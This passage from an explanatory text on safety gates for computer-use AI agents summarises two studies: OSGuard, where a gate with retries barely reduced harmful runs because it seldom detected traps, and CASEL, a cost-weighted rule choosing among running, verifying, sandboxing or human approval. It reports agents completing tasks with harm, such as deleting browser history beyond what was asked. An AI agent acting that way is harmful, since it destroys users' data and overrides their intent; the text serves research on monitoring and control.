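*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found almost no benefit from a similar arrangement. The agent operated a desktop computer on 45 ordinary tasks with a hidden trap. For example, it had to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history without deleting the others. When the gate blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise its proposal up to twice.

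| | No gate | Gate with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with harm | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped by the gate | – | 2 |

The gate turned one harmful run into a safe one, stopped another harmful run, and also stopped a run that would have succeeded. The retries had little chance to help because an explanation can redirect an agent only after the gate blocks it, and the gate seldom detected the danger. Its accuracy was 80% on the benchmark's individual actions overall, but only about 50% on those from tasks with traps.

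### Choosing how closely to look

Checking everything closely would be slow, so a gate also needs a rule for when to check. Auto mode's first stage is one such rule, and it can be cautious without a pessimistic estimate. Suppose a harm is 60 times as bad as a false block, and a second look is always correct and only a hundredth as bad as a false block. By the threshold formula, the gate should then take a second look whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.02%. A calibrated estimate therefore leads to many checks and few blocks.

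*CASEL* applies this reasoning to a whole range of responses. The gate can run an action, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, or ask a person to approve it. It picks the response with the lowest total of

(share of risk that remains) × (probability of failure) × (severity) + (cost of the response)

In the simulation, verifying an action leaves 42% of the risk, using a sandbox leaves 15%, and human approval leaves 4%. Approval is the most burdensome, and a sandbox is available only for reversible actions. With the paper's example weights, the gate runs an irreversible action of the greatest severity (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) if its failure probability is below about 3.5%, verifies it between 3.5% and about 9%, and requires human approval above that. For example, it would run a branch deletion with an estimated failure probability of 2%, but would verify it first if the estimate were 5%.

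*CASEL* compares this rule with others that use the same amount of computing for checks. When a gate with the same responses used only the probability of failure, 14.8% of tasks included a severe harm. Weighing severity and cost as well reduced this to 7.0%. A simpler gate, which ranked actions by probability times severity and gave the highest-ranked ones the strongest check available, had a rate of 5.8% but sent 45% more actions to a person. Removing the sandbox and human approval, so that the gate could only verify, raised the rate to 15.5%.

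The rate still depended on the quality of the estimates. With uncalibrated scores, it rose from 7.0% to 8.2%. Halving every estimated probability raised it to 16.6%, since fewer actions then looked risky enough to check. The weights and the share of risk that each response removes are assumptions, so the simulation is useful for comparing rules but not for predicting how much harm a real gate would prevent.

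*CASEL* also tested ambiguous requests, such as "clean up old branches". Verification and sandboxes can't resolve the ambiguity, because a command can work perfectly and still not be what the user wanted. In a simulation where a tenth of actions were ambiguous, asking the user what they meant cut the share of tasks with severe harm from 19.1% to 8.4%. The gate asked about 9.8% of actions, which is often enough that real users might soon stop reading the questions.
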